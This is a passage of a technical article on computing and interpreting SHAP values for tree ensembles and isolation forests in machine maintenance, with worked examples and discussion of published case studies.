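Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, removed most of the dependence on depth without changing what the values mean. They replace the totals with an average. They treat every other input as known with probability $p$, work out the expected step for input $i$, and average it over all $p$ from 0 to 1. For A the expected step is $0.32 \times (1 + 1.5p)$, which averages 0.56 as before. In practice, eight fixed values of $p$ were enough to reach the precision of the computer's arithmetic, even for very deep trees.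 On 12 XGBoost models, the method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the original on an ordinary processor. Wettenstein and colleagues merged it into XGBoost for the release after 3.2.0. The SHAP library calls XGBoost's own code for these values, so its users get the faster version too.

### The marginal variant

The marginal variant compares the alarm with one background record at a time and averages the results. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, gave the first detailed proof that it works. Their argument concerns a single path to a leaf, where each test has one of four outcomes:

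- Both records pass, and the test makes no difference.
- Neither passes, so no mixture of the two records can reach the leaf, and it contributes nothing.
- Only the alarm passes, so this reading has to come from the alarm.
- Only the background record passes, so this reading has to come from the background record.

If one input would have to come from both records, because the tree tests it twice, the leaf is again out of reach. Otherwise exactly one way of mixing the relevant readings leads to the leaf. Let $a$ be the number of inputs that must come from the alarm and $b$ the number that must come from the background record. A leaf with the value $c$ then contributes

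$$+\,c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!} \quad\text{and}\quad -\,c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

to each input of the two kinds respectively. A program can store these fractions in advance, so it never has to list the groups.

In the correlated example there are only four kinds of background record:

| Background record | Share of records | Value for A | Value for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition holds | 78% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
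| Only A holds | 12% | 0 | 1 |
| Only B holds | 2% | 1 | 0 |
| Both hold | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.41 | 0.51 |

When only A holds in the background record, low speed is the only difference between that record and the alarm, so low speed gets all the credit. The values in the table don't depend on which condition the tree tests first.

This variant takes about $TLR$ steps per alarm, where $R$ is the number of background records. With the 200 records that Lundberg and colleagues used, the model above needs 1.28 million steps. That is manageable for one alarm, but the computing time adds up across a fleet. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) explained 8,000 records from a small model of 20 trees, using the same 8,000 as background. The SHAP library's marginal algorithm took 295 seconds and the path-dependent one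 took 0.09 seconds.

Newer algorithms close much of that gap. They sort the background records through the tree once and reuse the counts for every alarm, so computing time grows with the number of alarms plus the number of background records, rather than with their product. Liu and colleagues' own algorithm needed 1.26 seconds for the same job. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) reports explaining 3 million records with 127 inputs against 5 million background records in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. The fastest earlier method on any hardware would have taken 44 minutes.

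CatBoost models can be explained without separate background data. Their trees use the same test at every branch on a given level, so the rule above would have four leaves, and the stored counts would give the 78%, 12%, 2% and 8% in the table. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) uses this to compute marginal SHAP values from the whole training set, with look-up tables prepared in advance.

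### One rule, two trees

Now draw the heat-dissipation tree with B at the root and A below it. It gives every record the same score as before. The training shares along the path to the failure leaf are now 0.1 for B and 0.8 for A, because A holds in 8 of the 10 records in every hundred where B holds. The multipliers become 10 for B and 1.25 for A, and the path-dependent values change completely:

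| Method | Value for A | Value for B |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, A at the root | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Path-dependent, B at the root | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Marginal, either tree | 0.41 | 0.51 |

An engineer who goes by the highest value would check the temperatures first in one case and the speed first in the other, even though the two models are interchangeable.

The cause is how the path-dependent variant treats correlation. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022) point out in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* that the branch weights for an unknown input ignore what is known about inputs elsewhere in the tree. If A is at the root and only B is known, the weight for A stays at 0.2, even though A holds in 80% of the records where B does. If only A is known, however, the weight for B is 0.4, the correct share among records where A holds. The calculation therefore reflects the correlation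 only when the known input is tested before the unknown one. The result is neither marginal SHAP nor conditional SHAP, which would use the correct share in both cases. When the inputs are independent, the path-dependent and marginal definitions agree.

Filom and colleagues proved that the ranking can change when the training algorithm could plausibly have produced either tree. Their model has two inputs between −1 and 1. The score is 2.03 if $x_2$ is negative. If $x_2$ is positive, the score is 1 if $x_1$ is negative and 2 if it is positive. They distributed the records so that splitting on $x_1$ first and splitting on $x_2$ first look almost equally good by the usual training criteria. For the 27% of records with a score of 1, their figures give path-dependent values of −0.49 for $x_1$ and −0.25 for $x_2$ if the tree splits on $x_2$ first, and −0.29 and −0.45 if it splits on $x_1$ first.

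Path-dependent values can even differ in sign between equivalent trees. In a proof by Liu and colleagues, the score is 10 if two inputs are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. For a record with both inputs low, the first input's path-dependent value is 4.25 in one tree and −1.25 in another, while its marginal value is 1.5 in both trees. More training data wouldn't help, because the first tree's path-dependent value settles at 4.25 as the number of records grows.

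Both proofs use single trees, and in an ensemble the effects of different tree shapes could partly cancel. Liu and colleagues' tests on real data suggest that the remaining effect is still large enough to matter. They trained XGBoost models on a large collection of public datasets and estimated the importance of the main effects and interactions that make up the SHAP values. In 33 of 96 datasets, the path-dependent estimates differed by more than 30% from those that used all the background data. Marginal estimates from only 100 background records differed by that much in nine datasets, and those from 50 records did so in 18.

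Marginal SHAP is the safer choice for a team that explains a few hundred alarms a day, because the crew shouldn't get a different leading sensor when a retrained model gives exactly the same scores. The usual argument for the path-dependent variant is speed, which matters little at that volume.

### What the library does by default

The documentation of the SHAP library sets out which variant a user gets. The relevant setting, `feature_perturbation`, has been "auto" by default since version 0.47:

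| Background data | Variant that "auto" selects | Output that the values can explain |
|---|---|---|
| None supplied | Path-dependent | Raw output only |
| Supplied | Marginal ("interventional") | Raw output, probability or log loss |

(Log loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. Explaining it requires the true labels, and shows which inputs make the model's errors larger or smaller.)

The simplest call, with a model and no data, therefore returns path-dependent values. shapiq, another Python library, uses the path-dependent variant unless the user asks for the marginal one and supplies a reference dataset. Readers of a maintenance report that mentions only "SHAP values" can't tell which variant produced them.

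The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen background records. But Liu and colleagues noted in June 2025 that the Python package used no more than 100, however many the user supplied. An engineer can check for this by comparing the explainer's base value, `expected_value`, with the model's average output over the full background set. If they differ, the package may have used only part of the data.

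Another option, `approximate`, uses only the order in which the tree tests its inputs instead of averaging over all orders. For the earlier example with independent conditions, it would return one row of the table of orders. The condition lower in the tree gets most of the credit, and the documentation includes a warning about this bias. Tree SHAP is fast enough without this option that an engineer rarely has a reason to use it.

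### Log-odds or probability

The "raw" output is the log-odds for an XGBoost classifier and the probability for a scikit-learn random forest. A SHAP value of 0.4 is therefore a large effect in the forest (40 percentage points) but usually a modest one in the XGBoost model. For the forest, Tree SHAP also returns two sets of values with opposite signs, one for "failure" and one for "no failure", so anyone who picks the wrong set will read every reason for the alarm as a reason against it.

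For a boosted model, the choice of scale can change the ranking as well as the units. Suppose an alarm has log-odds of 1, a probability of 73%, and the background consists of ten records:

- Four differ from the alarm only in tool wear. Their log-odds are −5, a probability of 0.7%.
- Six differ from it only in torque. Their log-odds are −2, a probability of 12%.

Each record differs from the alarm in one reading, so that reading gets the whole difference in the model's output. In log-odds, tool wear gets 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and torque gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. In probability, tool wear gets 0.4 × 72.4 ≈ 29 percentage points and torque gets 0.6 × 61.2 ≈ 37. Tool wear therefore ranks first in log-odds but second in probability. The ranking changes because the gap between −5 and −2 is 3 units in log-odds but only 11 percentage points in probability.

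Both rankings are correct, but the alarm threshold can make one more useful. The costs assumed by Dhande and colleagues justified an alarm at a probability of only 2.4%. A record whose probability rises from 0.5% to 3% crosses that threshold, but its SHAP values add up to only 2.5 percentage points. In log-odds they add up to 1.8, which makes the separate contributions easier to see. Probability is the natural scale for a manager comparing expected costs, because multiplying a cost by its probability gives the expected loss.

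The path-dependent variant can't explain the probability of a boosted model, because it handles each tree separately and the trees' outputs add up to log-odds, not probability. The marginal variant can, but Lundberg and colleagues describe their method as an approximation, because they found no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for a nonlinear transformation of the output. The values still add up to the correct total in probability, but the share assigned to each sensor may be slightly off.

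### What the alarm is compared with

Laberge and Pequignot describe marginal SHAP values as answers to the question of why a model gives one case a higher score than another. The background data supply the cases used for comparison, so an engineer who changes those data is asking a different question.

The heat-dissipation alarm shows how much this matters. If the rates are the same as in the correlated example and heat dissipation is the only kind of failure, the healthy records are the 92% in which at least one condition is absent.

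| Background data | Question | Small temperature difference | Low speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | Why is the score above the overall average? | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Healthy records | Why is it above that of a healthy machine? | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Healthy records at the same load and speed | Why is it above that of a healthy machine doing the same job? | 1 | 0 |

Leaving out the failures changes little here because they are only 8% of the records. It would matter more in a dataset with as many failures as healthy records, since the average score would then be 0.5 and the values would add up to only the other 0.5. Matching the load and speed gives low speed a value of zero, as the slow cutting job did earlier, and assigns all the credit to the temperatures.

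The same thing happens with the individual sensor readings. The alarm had an air temperature of 302.5 K, a process temperature of 310.8 K, a speed of 1,350 rpm and a torque of 50 Nm. Suppose the model follows the heat-dissipation rule exactly, and compare the alarm with one healthy record at a time, with the same product quality and tool wear:

| Healthy record | Air | Process | Speed | Torque | SHAP values that aren't zero |
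|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary job | 300 K | 310 K | 1,500 rpm | 40 Nm | Air 0.5, speed 0.5 |
| The same job in cooler air | 300 K | 310 K | 1,350 rpm | 50 Nm | Air 1 |
| The same job in equally warm air | 302.5 K | 312.5 K | 1,350 rpm | 50 Nm | Process 1 |

In the second row, the alarm's air temperature alone brings the difference down to 7.5 K, so the warm air accounts for the alarm. In the third row, the air is equally warm, and the alarm differs in its process temperature, which is 1.7 K lower. Both statements are true, but an engineer who saw only one might conclude that the other temperature didn't matter.

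For most alarms, the most useful comparison is with healthy records from the same kind of job, because a crew already knows that a heavy cut at low speed differs from a light one. But matching records this way hides the effect of whatever is held constant, including a low speed that the crew could correct. If the crew suspects that someone chose the wrong speed for the job, it should match on product and material and let the speed vary.

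Matching also leaves fewer background records. Ten thousand records may contain only a few dozen with nearly the same speed and torque, and Filom and colleagues show that the squared error of marginal SHAP values is roughly inversely proportional to the number of background records. Wider limits on speed and torque bring in more records but make the comparison less exact. The team should also leave out records from the days before each known failure, because a machine that broke down on Friday may have been labelled "healthy" on Thursday.

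The path-dependent variant offers none of these choices because its background is the data that passed through the trees during training. Some teams copy failure records many times to give the model more failures to learn from. The copies also count toward the share of records in each branch, so the variant compares each alarm with a fleet in which breakdowns are far more common than in the real one.

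## Reading explanations of single alarms and of a whole fleet

Explaining all 10,000 milling records produces 60,000 SHAP values, six for each record. Engineers use a waterfall plot to read the values for a single alarm, and bar charts, beeswarm plots and dependence plots to read the values for many records at once. Each of the plots that cover many records leaves something out, and a rare kind of failure is easy to miss in them.

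### One alarm in a waterfall plot

A waterfall plot starts at the bottom with the average score over the background data. Each row then adds one input's SHAP value, and the top row ends at the alarm's own score. Red bars raise the score, blue bars lower it, and the plot prints each reading beside the input's name. For the heat-dissipation alarm, a boosted model with a background average of −4 and a final score of 0.5 might produce these rows (the values are invented for illustration):

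| Input and reading | SHAP value (log-odds) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature, 302.5 K | +1.9 | 0.5 |
| Speed, 1,350 rpm | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Process temperature, 310.8 K | +0.9 | −3.2 |
| Tool wear, 100 min | −0.6 | −4.1 |
| Torque, 50 Nm | +0.4 | −3.5 |
| Product quality, L | +0.1 | −3.9 |
| Background average | | −4.0 |

The running totals only position the bars. The library sorts the rows by size, and −1.4 is not the score the model would give if the air temperature were unknown. Converting the totals into probabilities is also misleading, because the air temperature bar would add 42 percentage points in the top row but only 9 at the bottom.

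Tool wear has a negative SHAP value because the background data include tools near the end of their life. Compared with those, a tool with 100 minutes of wear makes an alarm less likely. A newer tool would not necessarily lower the score further. At 50 Nm, the overstrain rule for an L product applies only above 220 minutes, and tool-wear failures start at 200. A model that had learned these rules would therefore give this machine the same score with any tool below 200 minutes, including a new one. *VARSHAP* (2025) describes the general problem: SHAP fills in missing readings from the whole dataset, so a value can reflect an input's average effect instead of the model's sensitivity near the record being explained.

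The guide to SHAP's *waterfall plot* has a similar puzzle, from a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted chance. A plot of one person can't show how a different gain would affect the prediction. Plotting many people shows that small gains lower the predicted chance of a high income more than no gain does.

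The plot has ten rows by default, and the library merges the smallest contributions into one of them. This doesn't affect the milling data. The Scania model has 114 inputs, so its plot would show nine of them and merge the other 105, whose positive and negative values would partly cancel.

### The average over all records

The most common fleet summary is the mean absolute SHAP value. For input $i$ and $n$ records,

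$$I_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_i^{(k)}\bigr|$$

where $\phi_i^{(k)}$ is the SHAP value of input $i$ in record $k$. Without the absolute values, contributions for and against an alarm would largely cancel. With them, the average loses its direction, so a bar chart can't show whether high torque raises the score or lowers it. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that such rankings remain the usual way to report SHAP for a whole model, without any indication of direction, uncertainty or stability.

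The average also combines how large an effect is with how often it occurs. An input that adds 0.05 to every record's prediction has the same average as one that adds 5 for one record in a hundred and nothing for the rest. This matters because practitioners typically discard inputs with a small average, as *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) notes.

In the milling data they could discard the wrong one. The UCI Machine Learning Repository counts 115 heat-dissipation failures in 10,000 records, or 1.15%. *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles* (2026) gives an overall failure rate of 3.4%, so heat dissipation accounts for about a third of all failures. Take a model with the following mean absolute values, again invented:

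| Records | Number | Air temperature | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-dissipation failures | 115 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Other failures | 225 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Healthy records | 9,660 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All failures | 340 | 0.74 | 1.49 |
| All records | 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

Averaged over all records, torque looks almost three times as important as air temperature. The average for air temperature is 0.12, and it would be 0.10 if the model relied on air temperature as little in heat-dissipation failures as it does elsewhere. Heat-dissipation failures therefore add only 0.02 to the average, although they make up a third of the breakdowns.

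If the model raised an alarm for every failure and nothing else, averaging over the alarms would increase air temperature's value to 0.74, but torque would still rank first because most failures don't involve heat dissipation. Air temperature ranks ahead in the heat-dissipation failures, by four to one, only when each failure mode is averaged separately. The guide to SHAP's *bar plot* shows how to draw separate bars for each group of records. In practice, an average over alarms also includes false alarms, which made up three in four alarms in the milling test by Dhande and colleagues, so a team should separate those too once inspections have identified them.

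Workshops often don't record the failure mode, but an analyst can still group the alarms by their SHAP values. SHAP's *heatmap plot* does this by default, placing records with the same score for the same reasons side by side. Lundberg and colleagues point out that this is easier than grouping the raw readings in one respect. SHAP values all have the units of the model's output, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how to scale temperature against torque. However, the groups reflect how the model scored the alarms, and one group can contain two different faults.

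The table also shows why a high global rank doesn't explain a particular alarm. Torque ranks first across the fleet, but in a heat-dissipation failure it contributes only a quarter as much as air temperature. Most of its average comes from the 9,660 healthy records, where its contributions may well be negative. An engineer who used the fleet ranking to investigate a heat-dissipation alarm would therefore check torque before air temperature.

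### Beeswarm and dependence plots

A beeswarm plot shows every record rather than an average. Each input has a row, where each record is a dot placed at its SHAP value for that input. Dots with similar values pile up, and their colour runs from blue for low readings to red for high ones. Lundberg and colleagues used such a plot for a model of mortality in 14,407 people. Blood protein had a small average effect, but a long tail of red dots showed that high blood protein greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. The 115 heat-dissipation failures would form a similar tail in the row for air temperature.

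However, that row may not appear on the plot. The library orders rows by mean absolute SHAP value and shows ten, so in a wide table it can leave out an input that matters only for a rare failure. The guide to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* suggests sorting by the largest absolute value instead. One odd record can distort that order, so the guide to SHAP's *scatter plot* recommends the 95th percentile as more robust. Heat dissipation failures make up only 1.15% of the records, so the 95th percentile would still be too low to capture them, but the 99th would be high enough.

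A dot's colour shows only its own input's reading. In the example alarm, the process temperature is less than 1 K above average, so its dot has a middling colour even if it lies far to the right. That position is due to the warm air, which appears in another row, and the reader can't tell which dot there belongs to the same alarm.

A dependence plot shows one input in more detail, with the reading on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If the input acts independently of the others, the dots follow a single line. Otherwise they spread out vertically. In the mortality model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 mmHg added from 0.2 to 0.6 to the logarithm of the risk. Colouring the dots by age showed that most of this spread came from high blood pressure raising the predicted risk more in younger people.

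The heat-dissipation rule produces the same pattern. With the earlier rates for independent conditions (a small temperature difference in 20% of records, low speed in 10%), the marginal SHAP value for speed takes four values:

| Speed below 1,380 rpm | Difference below 8.6 K | Model's score | SHAP value for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.54 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.09 |
| No | Yes | 0 | −0.06 |
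| No | No | 0 | −0.01 |

The plot would have two levels of dots on each side of 1,380 rpm, and colouring them by temperature difference would separate the levels. Machines with a score of 0 get the value of 0.09, so a positive contribution doesn't imply that anything is wrong. Dots at different speeds come from different records, so moving along the axis compares one machine with another and doesn't show what happens when a single machine speeds up.

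### Interaction values

Lundberg and colleagues also proposed a way to calculate how much of a SHAP value comes from an input alone and how much from its combination with others. The interaction value of inputs $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\,\Bigl(v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\Bigr)$$

The term in large brackets is the change in score from knowing both inputs, minus the changes from knowing each one alone. The 2 in the denominator splits this difference equally between $\Phi_{ij}$ and $\Phi_{ji}$. Subtracting all of an input's interaction values from its SHAP value leaves its main effect.

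For the heat-dissipation rule, the brackets come to 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.72, so each condition receives 0.36. The main effects are 0.44 − 0.36 = 0.08 for the temperature difference (A) and 0.54 − 0.36 = 0.18 for low speed (B). The "or" rule with the same rates gives a very different result:

| Rule | Main effect of A | Main effect of B | Interaction, both halves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
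| A and B | 0.08 | 0.18 | +0.72 | 0.98 |
| A or B | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.72 | 0.72 |

Here the sign of the interaction value distinguishes two rules that ordinary SHAP values do not. It is positive when the alarm requires both conditions and negative when either one is enough. An engineer who sees a large positive interaction has some reason to expect that fixing one condition will clear the alarm, and can check this by rerunning the model.

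The sign can change with the output scale, so this works best as a hint. Interaction values also cover only pairs. The overstrain rule depends on tool wear, torque and product quality together, so the calculation divides that joint effect among three pairs. An engineer can read through the 15 pairs formed by six inputs, but the 114 inputs of the Scania model form 6,441. Computing interaction values also multiplies the running time of path-dependent Tree SHAP by roughly the number of inputs.

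### Force curves from crimped wires

*Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues, 2025) applies SHAP to crimping, which joins a wire to a metal terminal by squeezing the terminal around it. A sensor records the force during each stroke of the press. The researchers made 1,617 joints, some deliberately faulty: 805 were sound, 515 lacked one to three strands of wire, and 297 had insulation caught in the crimp. They represented each joint as a row of 500 force readings. A random forest of 150 trees sorted 324 test joints into the three classes with 95.9% accuracy. It passed four of the 163 defective joints as sound and rejected six of the 161 sound ones.

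A single force reading means little to an operator. In one example, the nine most important readings had values of 0.01 to 0.02 each, while the other 491 together had 0.66. Hofmann and colleagues therefore averaged the SHAP values over four phases of the stroke and coloured the force curve accordingly. The totals below are those averages multiplied by the number of readings in each phase:

| Phase | Readings | Missing strands: average | Missing strands: total | Caught insulation: average | Caught insulation: total |
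|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | 75 | 0.0008 | 0.06 | 0.0004 | 0.03 |
| Rolling in | 75 | 0.0020 | 0.15 | 0.0009 | 0.07 |
| Compression | 195 | 0.0017 | 0.33 | 0.0027 | 0.53 |
| Springback | 155 | 0.0003 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.07 |

For missing strands, the ranking of the phases depends on whether one averages or sums their SHAP values. Hofmann and colleagues use the average and name rolling-in as the most relevant phase. But SHAP values are meant to be added, and the total for compression is more than twice the total for rolling-in.

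To check the explanations, they retrained the forest with some phases blanked out or removed. Accuracy fell to 86.1% without the compression phase but stayed at 94.8% or higher when any other single phase was left out. They conclude that the highlighted phases drive the forest's decisions. The result fits the totals better than the averages, since removing the rolling-in phase caused only two more errors in 324. The test is only indirect evidence of what the original forest used, because a retrained forest is a different model whose accuracy depends on how well the remaining phases can replace the missing ones.

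Two process experts also rated the phases from 0 to 3. For missing strands, both gave compression a 3, which matched the coloured display. For caught insulation, one expert rated the rolling in phase 3 and the other rated it 2, and both rated springback 0. But the display highlighted compression, with some support from springback. Hofmann and colleagues count this as overall agreement, which seems generous. The display rescales its colours for each curve, so differences between phases can stand out even when all the SHAP values are small.

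### Scania trucks and the explanation of false alarms

The crimping forest was usually right. The XGBoost model that Dimidov and colleagues trained on Scania's Component X was not, at least when it raised an urgent alarm. The data have five classes, which Kharazian and colleagues define by the time left before a failure. Class 4 means six time steps or fewer, classes 3, 2 and 1 extend to 12, 24 and 48 steps, and class 0 covers everything beyond that. (Class 0 must also include trucks with no recorded failure, since nine in ten trucks in the training data had none.) In the test set, the model put most trucks of every class in class 4:

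| True class | Trucks | Put in class 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,903 | 2,928 |
| 1 | 26 | 22 |
| 2 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 41 | 39 |
| 4 | 60 | 51 |
| All | 5,045 | 3,052 |

Only 51 of the 3,052 urgent alarms, or one in 60, were for trucks actually in class 4. Dimidov and colleagues call such models highly effective at detecting imminent failures. The model here caught 85% of the class 4 trucks, but picking 3,052 trucks at random would have caught about 60%.

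The dataset's penalties encourage this behaviour because putting a class-0 truck in class 4 carries a penalty of 10, while the opposite mistake carries one of 500. Putting every truck in class 4 would give a total penalty of 49,671, exactly the figure Dimidov and colleagues list for an earlier XGBoost entry. Their own model's total penalty was 37,733, and 78% of it came from the 2,928 class-0 trucks.

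Their SHAP analysis ranks `time_step`, which records how long the truck has been using Component X, first across all classes. Medium-to-low values of this input strongly raised the score for class 4. So did high values of several usage counters, which they interpret as accumulated stress. They report that low values of two other inputs supported class 0, and interpret these as a sign of early use. These results seem contradictory, since a short time in service counts towards failure while signs of early use count towards health. Perhaps the model gives high class 4 scores to trucks that built up high counts in a short time. A dependence plot of `time_step` coloured by one of the counters could show such a combination, which a beeswarm plot can't.

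Another possible explanation is that a long time in service marks the trucks that were never repaired. In the training data, a repaired truck's last readout usually comes just before the repair, while a healthy truck's record continues until observation ends. Kharazian and colleagues cut the test histories off at a random readout, so healthy trucks appear there with shorter times in service, which the model associates with failure. The model put 14% of class-0 trucks in class 4 on the training data and 60% on the test data. Overfitting probably accounts for part of that gap. But if the cut-off accounts for much of it, the SHAP ranking correctly reflects a flaw in the model and is little evidence of how Component X wears out.

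Dimidov and colleagues found no dominant pattern for classes 1 to 3, which they attribute to the classes' ambiguity. The model correctly classified only one of the 82 test trucks in these classes, so explanations of why it predicted them have little bearing on the trucks' condition.

The values in a waterfall plot add up to the model's score whether the alarm is true or false, because SHAP explains the score and does not use what the workshop later finds. In a beeswarm plot of all the urgent alarms, 96% of the dots in each row would come from class-0 trucks, so the plot would mainly show how the model misjudges ordinary trucks. That is useful for improving the model, but a fleet manager could easily mistake the plot for a list of the signs of imminent failure.

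Plotting the 51 correct urgent alarms separately from the 2,928 urgent alarms on class-0 trucks would help the manager more. If the same inputs rank highest in both groups, with similar values, the explanations give no grounds for dismissing any particular alarm. If the groups differ, the manager could use that to help decide which trucks to inspect first, although a pattern found in 51 trucks would need checking on new ones.

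## Explaining isolation forests, which learn without failure labels

The Scania classifier learned from repair records, but a plant without such records can use an isolation forest. Tree SHAP also works on these forests, but the signs of its values often mean the opposite of what they mean for a classifier.

### From random cuts to a score

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Brito, Susto and colleagues, 2021) describes how an isolation forest grows. Each tree starts with a random sample of the data, typically a few hundred records. The algorithm picks a sensor at random, picks a random threshold within that sensor's range, and splits the records at that threshold. It repeats this on each side until every record is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. It uses no labels and does not optimize the splits.

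An unusual record tends to take fewer cuts to isolate than a normal one. Lecture slides from the University of Bucharest reproduce an example from the 2008 paper that introduced the method, in which a normal point took 12 cuts to isolate and an anomaly took four.

The path length of a record $x$ in one tree is

$$h(x) = \text{leaf depth} + c(n), \qquad c(n) = 2\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n\right) - 2$$

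where $n$ is the number of training records in the leaf that $x$ reaches. The term $c(n)$ estimates how many more cuts the tree would have needed if it had continued, and it is zero for a leaf with one record. The forest averages the path lengths over its trees and converts the average $\bar h(x)$ into a score,

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(\psi)}$$

where $\psi$ is the number of records in each tree's sample. A record with an average path gets 0.5, and scores close to 1 indicate anomalies.

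Take four milling records, with the difference between process and air temperature as the only input. One is the heat-dissipation alarm, at 8.3 K. The range from 8.3 to 10.3 K is 2 K wide, and 1.6 K of it lies between the alarm and its nearest neighbour, so the first cut isolates the alarm 80% of the time. Working through all the possible cuts gives:

| Temperature difference | Average path length | Score |
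|---|---|---|
| 8.3 K | 1.21 | 0.68 |
| 9.9 K | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| 10.1 K | 2.89 | 0.40 |
| 10.3 K | 2.30 | 0.48 |

### What SHAP divides up, and why the signs flip

Tree SHAP needs an output that adds up across trees. It can explain path lengths, which add up this way, but not the score $s$, which is an exponential of their average. *Explaining Outliers using Isolation Forest and Shapley Interactions* (Visser, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes SHAP for these forests as an explanation of path length, where shorter paths indicate an outlier.

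Suppose a tree grown on 256 records makes only two cuts. The first, on torque, halves the records. The second, on air temperature, splits the half containing the alarm into groups of 126 and 2, with the alarm in the smaller group. The alarm's path length is 2 + 1 = 3, compared with an average of 10.3 for the tree. The path-dependent SHAP values are −5.8 for air temperature and −1.5 for torque, which add up to the difference of −7.3. Both values are negative because both readings made the record look more unusual.

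Converting path length into a score doesn't always reverse the signs, because software packages define the score differently. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gives lower scores to more abnormal records and negative scores to outliers. It does this by negating $s$ and then subtracting an offset, according to the documentation of yobx, a tool that converts scikit-learn models to another format.

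| Output explained | An anomaly has | A reading that makes the record unusual gets |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | A low value | A negative SHAP value |
| Original score $s$ | A high value | A positive SHAP value |
| scikit-learn's score | A low value | A negative SHAP value |

On a standard waterfall plot of path length, then, the blue bars show the reasons for the alarm, though someone used to classifiers would read them as reasons against it. Users can quickly check the direction by setting one reading to an absurd value, rerunning the explanation and seeing which way that reading's bar points.

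The scale matters, though less than it does for a boosted classifier. With samples of 256 records, shortening the average path from 10 to 8 raises $s$ by 0.07, and shortening it from 6 to 4 raises $s$ by 0.10.

### Unusual records on healthy machines

*On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) proved that the method is effective at detecting points that are geometrically isolated in a sample. An isolated point doesn't necessarily indicate a broken machine, and the milling rules show how much isolation and failure can differ.

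Random cuts would quickly isolate a record with a torque of 70 Nm, three standard deviations above average, a speed of 1,200 rpm, a new tool and a temperature difference of 10 K. Yet this record meets no failure rule, and its power of about 8,800 W is just inside the limit. The record behind the heat-dissipation alarm does meet a failure rule, but a forest trained on the raw columns could easily pass it as normal. Its air temperature is 1.25 standard deviations above average, its torque is one above, and its process temperature is even closer to average.

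*Towards Transparent and Efficient Anomaly Detection in Industrial Processes through ExIFFI* (Frizzo, Borsatti and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for five real packaging machines of the same type. The study used hourly records of alarms and machine states to rank the inputs that set anomalies apart. On four machines the top input measured idle time, and on the fifth it was the percentage of scheduled downtime. A planned stop is unusual, but it doesn't mean anything is wrong with the machine. Frizzo and colleagues see the consistency across machines as a good sign. It probably is a good sign that the rankings describe the detector well, but a crew can't do much with an alarm that mainly reports an idle machine.

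Faults can also be too common to look unusual. An isolation forest works best when anomalies are scattered, because a fault that produces many similar records forms a cluster that takes many cuts to break up. The forest's average precision was only 0.36 on server data where the anomalies came in long unbroken stretches, against 0.85 on data from a simulated chemical plant. SHAP can't help with faults the forest misses, since there is no alarm to explain.

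### Scores built from the forest's own cuts

Several methods skip Shapley values and read the importance of each sensor directly from the cuts along a record's path. The best known is DIFFI (Depth-based Isolation Forest Feature Importance), which Carletti, Terzi and Susto introduced in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI* (2020). The version for single records, Local-DIFFI, gives every cut on a path the same credit,

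$$\frac{1}{h} - \frac{1}{h_{\max}}$$

where $h$ is the depth of the record's leaf and $h_{\max}$ is the depth it would have if every cut halved the data. A sensor's score is its average credit over all the cuts where it appears, so it scores well if it tends to appear on short paths.

Kartha, Gautrais and Vercruyssen (2021), in *Why Are You Weird?*, object that this rewards a useless cut as much as the cut that did the isolating. They credit each cut with

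$$\log_2\left(\frac{\text{records before the cut}}{\text{records left with } x}\right) - 1$$

A cut that takes 256 records down to 128 gets a credit of 0, and one that takes 256 down to 1 gets a credit of 7. The credits along a path add up to the number of cuts saved compared with a perfectly balanced tree. The method divides up this saving in path length, much as SHAP does, but it does not account for what would have happened if a reading were unknown.

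ExIFFI explains the extended isolation forest, a variant whose cuts can slant across several sensors at once. For each cut, it divides the number of records before the cut by the number after, then multiplies the result by each sensor's weight in the cut's direction. It then corrects for how heavily the cuts happened to use each sensor. To rank sensors across the whole dataset, it divides each sensor's importance among outliers by its importance among inliers.

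The methods disagree even about the two-cut tree. The last row below is a simpler score that gives each cut 1/(depth + 1), counting the first cut as depth 0:

| Method | Torque (256 to 128 records) | Air temperature (128 to 2 records) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP on path length | −1.5 | −5.8 |
| Local-DIFFI | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| *Why Are You Weird?* | 0 | 5 |
| ExIFFI's ratio, for straight cuts | 2 | 64 |
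| Depth-weighted vote | 1 | 0.5 |

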